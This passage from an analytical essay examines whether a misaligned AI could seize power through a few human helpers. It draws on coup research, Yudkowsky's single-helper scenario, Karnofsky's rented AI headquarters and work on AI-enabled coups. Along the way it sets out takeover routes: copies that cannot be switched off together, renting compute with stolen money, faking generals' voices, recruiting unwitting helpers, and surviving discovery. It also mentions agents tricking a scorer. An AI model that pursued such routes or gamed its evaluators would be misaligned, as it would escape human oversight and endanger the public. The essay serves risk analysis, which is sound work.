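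Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. A critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. AI has outdone professional fundraisers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, but this doesn't settle the matter, because such a gift is hardly against the giver's interests. Even if the prediction about persuasion fails, Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power still holds.

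### Coups as a test case

Coups may be the best evidence that a small group can take over a country. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed people involved in several in Ghana. He treats a coup as a coordination game rather than a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition of such games as "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing".

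Most officers don't want to fight their own army, and they especially don't want to be on the losing side. So each tries to guess which side the others will join. An army can stay loyal to a government that most of its officers dislike, because each expects the rest to defend it.

Imagine 100 officers. One will act alone, another will join once one person has acted, another once two have, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up joining. Now suppose the officer who was waiting for one companion decides to wait for two. Nobody follows the first officer, and the coup has a single supporter. The two groups have almost identical opinions, yet one overthrows the government and the other does nothing. (The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this example in 1978 to explain riots.)

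A few people can therefore have great influence if they change what everybody else expects. This is why coup-makers seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, described another tactic in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025). The plotters call a meeting of senior commanders, declare that everybody present supports the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others support it. Davidson thinks a tenth of the military could be enough to start such a shift, even if most of the rest would prefer the old government.

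A low limit on how persuasive an AI can be would be less of an obstacle here, because the AI would only need to mislead the officers about what their colleagues will do. An AI that could imitate generals' voices and faces might do this well. But officers who know about such fakes would presumably check with people they trust, or wait.

Modern communications also help those resisting a coup. In 2016, plotters in Turkey took over a major television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach (2017) concludes in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that controlling all the sources of information in a modern country is nearly impossible.

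### Who has to comply in a coup

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, counted 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 succeeded. Officers from the political elite, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and junta members, succeeded in 76.4% of the attempts they led, while other officers succeeded in 29% of theirs.

This suggests that a useful position matters a lot, but senior officers may also be better at judging when to try, which would explain some of the difference. An AI that deceived one chief of staff wouldn't have a 76.4% chance of taking over the country, because the officers in the data wanted power and knew what they were doing, while a deceived officer might stop as soon as he understood what was happening. The researchers also counted a coup as successful if the plotters held power for ten days, so a success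 in the data doesn't imply lasting control.

Powell and Thyne (2011) define coup-makers as elites within the state apparatus. An AI outside the state would need such people to act for it publicly, at the risk of their lives.

Even the support of several people at the top may not be enough to take power. When senior Soviet officials attempted a coup in August 1991, all the high-level officers supported them, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Orbach describes how Boris Yeltsin's side, which had much less force, convinced the army and the public that the plotters had no support. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament.

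One person in a useful position can also stop a coup. In February 1936, junior Japanese officers occupied large parts of central Tokyo with more than a thousand soldiers, and some senior officers seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt. Hardly anyone would openly defy a man they considered divine, and the revolt collapsed within days.

Orbach thinks this case shows that Singh gives too little weight to ideology and civilians. He also notes that seven of the book's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. The Strategy Bridge adds that one of those seven, a 1967 attempt, failed when officers arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than a calculation about who would win. If so, an AI that could manipulate officers' expectations would still have to deal with people who didn't choose sides based on who they expected to win.

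After a successful coup, the plotters also have to govern the country, which takes just as many people even if coordination can let fewer of them seize power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with it.

### Why an AI might do better than a swindler

One good reply to the historical argument from those who worry about AI is that criminals cheat each other, quarrel over money and inform on each other to get shorter sentences, while copies of one AI might pool everything they obtained, as long as they had the same goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together more readily than most criminals do, although they shared only the limited aim of tricking a scorer. But copies also share weaknesses, so a bank that learned to recognise one copy's lies could probably recognise the others'.

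Another reply is that an AI could use money to rent computing power and run more copies of itself. A human swindler who steals $15 million might buy houses and cars, or hire assistants who want a share, but none has been able to turn money directly into more swindlers with the same skills and aims. If a suitable chip costs $2 an hour to rent, $15 million pays for about 850 chips for a year.

The copies could then earn more money, honestly or otherwise. If the AI's funds grew by 10% a month after costs, it would take about 44 months to turn $15 million into $1 billion. At a 5% monthly risk that someone discovers the scheme and shuts it down, the AI would have only about a 10% chance of lasting that long. Faster growth or better hiding could raise that chance a lot. But if the copies can earn that much from ordinary work, the AI might not have needed to steal its starting money.

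Another historical case looks more favorable to the AI than False Dmitry's. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and fewer than 200 Spaniards captured Atahualpa, the ruler of the Inca empire. For months afterwards, Atahualpa gave orders from captivity and his subjects obeyed, delivering a huge ransom in gold and silver. By capturing one man, the Spaniards gained influence over millions of people.

But the Spaniards had horses and steel weapons, and the Inca empire had just been through an epidemic and a civil war. After they killed Atahualpa in 1533, they relied on large numbers of local allies, and it took them nearly 40 years to defeat the last Inca stronghold. So a few outsiders can take over a state with the help of one captive, but the Spaniards also had these other advantages.

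### If machines do the work of the many

The historical argument depends heavily on rulers needing other people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could change this. In the interview with Filan, Davidson says that a head of state who tries to seize power today has to keep the support of officials, soldiers and others, many of whom have moral limits. American soldiers, for example, feel strongly bound by the constitution and expect their colleagues to feel the same. AI systems that could do these people's jobs might follow the leader's instructions.

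He is most worried about robots that could fully replace soldiers. He says it might be legal under current law to program them to obey the head of state. He also thinks plotters could succeed if only 10% of the robots were secretly loyal to them and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

The strongest reply to the sceptics is probably that automation could put control of an army in the hands of a few people. A tenth of an army of 100,000 is 10,000 soldiers, who would be hard to recruit in secret. In an automated army of the same size, the important people might be the few who write, approve and install the robots' instructions. There would be far fewer useful positions, but each would give an AI much more power.

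*AI-enabled coups* is mainly about people who use AI to seize power, rather than an AI that uses people to do so, but the two could be hard to separate. A commenter on the paper points out that someone who attempted such a coup would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. A misaligned AI, meaning one with aims its developers didn't intend, might then take power for itself, having needed to persuade only one ambitious leader to do what he already wanted.

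But this would be possible only after governments had given AI systems weapons and government posts. Davidson says mature democracies have been quite resistant to military coups so far. He is more worried about elected leaders who remove the checks on their power bit by bit, as in Venezuela. Even with an AI's help, such a leader would have to win a long series of public political struggles against people who may have capable AIs of their own.

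### One act that nobody can undo

Some acts don't need anybody's continuing cooperation. If a helper released a dangerous virus, or copied a secret AI model onto computers abroad, it might not matter if he regretted it an hour later, and arresting him wouldn't undo it. The historical argument is much weaker for such acts, because it is mostly about the difficulty of keeping control.

One helper is enough only if one person can complete the act and everything else is ready beforehand. Some of the most dangerous acts fail the first condition, since nuclear weapons have two-person rules to prevent anyone from acting alone. Most fail the second. For example, someone who opens a laboratory freezer can release only what is already in it.

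An irreversible act may also give the AI no power. In June 1914, a 19-year-old Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, shot the heir to the Austrian throne with weapons obtained through a Serbian intelligence officer. The First World War followed, and neither man could control it. The war eventually led to the South Slav state that Princip wanted, but he died in prison before the war ended, and the Serbian authorities had already executed the officer.

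An AI that caused a catastrophe would have a similar problem if it still depended on people to run its power stations and repair its chips. An AI that didn't care about surviving could ignore this, which would make it dangerous without giving it power. Copying a model would be more useful to an AI seeking power, because nobody can recall a copy once it has left. But the AI would still have to find computers to run the copy and keep control of them.

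### The single helper

In Yudkowsky's scenario, one person mixes the contents of some vials, and the AI's new technology carries out the rest of the plan. Finding that person is the easiest part. People have hosted laptops and posted parcels for strangers without knowing why, and mixing samples for a supposed research project may not seem much odder. An AI that could ask millions of people could probably find someone to do it.

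Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of finding a helper but only a 1% chance that its biological design works. Its plan then has about a 1% chance of success. If the chance of finding a helper falls to 50%, the plan's chance falls to 0.5%. If the chance of finding a helper stays at 99% but the design has a 50% chance of working, the plan's chance rises to nearly 50%. Someone who doubts the scenario should therefore spend much more time on whether the design would work than on whether the AI could find a helper.

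Critics object that new technology usually takes more than intelligence. Engineers need specialised equipment and materials, and they learn a lot from failed prototypes. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to large-scale production. Nobody has done most of the experiments that would show how to build the machines in Yudkowsky's scenario, and an AI can't get all the missing results by thinking.

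Thinking might replace some experiments. DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins that would once have taken a laboratory months or years to work out. A much more capable AI might get further with existing data than human scientists have. But predicting the shape of a natural protein is much easier than designing a new machine with many parts that works the first time it is built.

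One naive helper would be enough only if the design worked the first time. If each design had a 10% chance of working, the AI would need ten attempts on average. The helper would have to run tests, measure the results and report them accurately, which takes training and a laboratory. Further orders would also give suppliers more chances to notice something. So the number of people the AI needs depends on its technical ability, and might range from one person for an afternoon, if the AI is extremely capable, to a research institute.

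### The rented headquarters

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how AIs could gain power without superhuman science. Human allies rent or buy property for an "AI headquarters", where the AIs earn money, develop weapons and build robots. By the time people understood the threat, the headquarters might be able to do so much damage that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack some small countries.

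He estimates the number of AIs by assuming that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for one year, a number he says would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces.

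Three hundred million copies of an AI wouldn't fit in a rented building. A chip that does 10^15 calculations per second could run ten copies, so they would need 30 million chips. At about a kilowatt each, the chips would use 30 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity demand of the United Kingdom. Most of the copies would have to stay in data centres that people own and guard, and can disconnect.

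A smaller headquarters is more plausible. On the same assumptions, 10,000 chips could run 100,000 copies and would use 10 megawatts. At $2 per chip-hour they would cost about $175 million a year, which is seven times what the Arup thieves took but only an eighth or so of the Bybit theft. So deception could in principle pay for a workforce the size of a large company's. (Real chips run less efficiently than this, and a human-level AI may need much more or much less computing power than Karnofsky assumed.)

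But 100,000 copies would be only one in 3,000 of the AIs in his scenario. If the others kept working for people, they could help look for the headquarters and defend against whatever it built. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among many AIs wouldn't help if they were willing to coordinate against humans. His argument therefore depends much more on AIs throughout the economy turning against humans together than on a few human allies.

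He also considers a world where people run very few AIs although plenty of computers are available. A single AI could then hack some servers, recruit a few allies and have them rent more. The operation might look like ordinary people running a trading business. A few helpers would matter much more there, because the AI would have hardly any competitors. That world is less like the present, when AI is already widely used.

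The headquarters would be most vulnerable after it became noticeable but before it could defend itself. Factories and robots take a long time to build, and they need materials, electricity and deliveries. During that time, police could enter the building, banks could freeze the headquarters' accounts and the owner could change her mind. Unlike North Korea, the AIs would have to build their defences in somebody else's country, without its government finding out.

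Another objection is that governments probably wouldn't leave such powerful AI to private companies. If they saw it as vital to their security, they might build protected sites with their own power supplies and run it there. This would make it much harder for an AI to hide in a rented building. But a government that trusted a misaligned AI could also give it a better headquarters than it could rent.

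### What would make a few people decisive

A few compliant people could give an AI decisive power only if the AI could survive being discovered. Otherwise, it would lose its gains at the first serious investigation. It could survive by having copies that nobody could find and switch off together, or a protector as strong as a state.

The AI would also need to increase the resources its helpers gave it. It could use stolen money to run more copies of itself, but those copies would have to earn more than they cost or make valuable discoveries.

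The AI would then need some way to do without the cooperation that rulers have always depended on. Robots could replace soldiers and workers, or governments could put AI systems in charge of weapons and administration. A new weapon that worked without testing might also be enough, if the AI could defend and repair its own computers afterwards. The AIs that people used to protect themselves would also have to join it or fail to stop it.

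Being more persuasive would help an AI with some of this, such as winning over the people who program military robots. But most of it depends on engineering, hacking, business and the behaviour of other AIs. An AI good enough at those might be able to hire the few people it still needed and pay them honestly.
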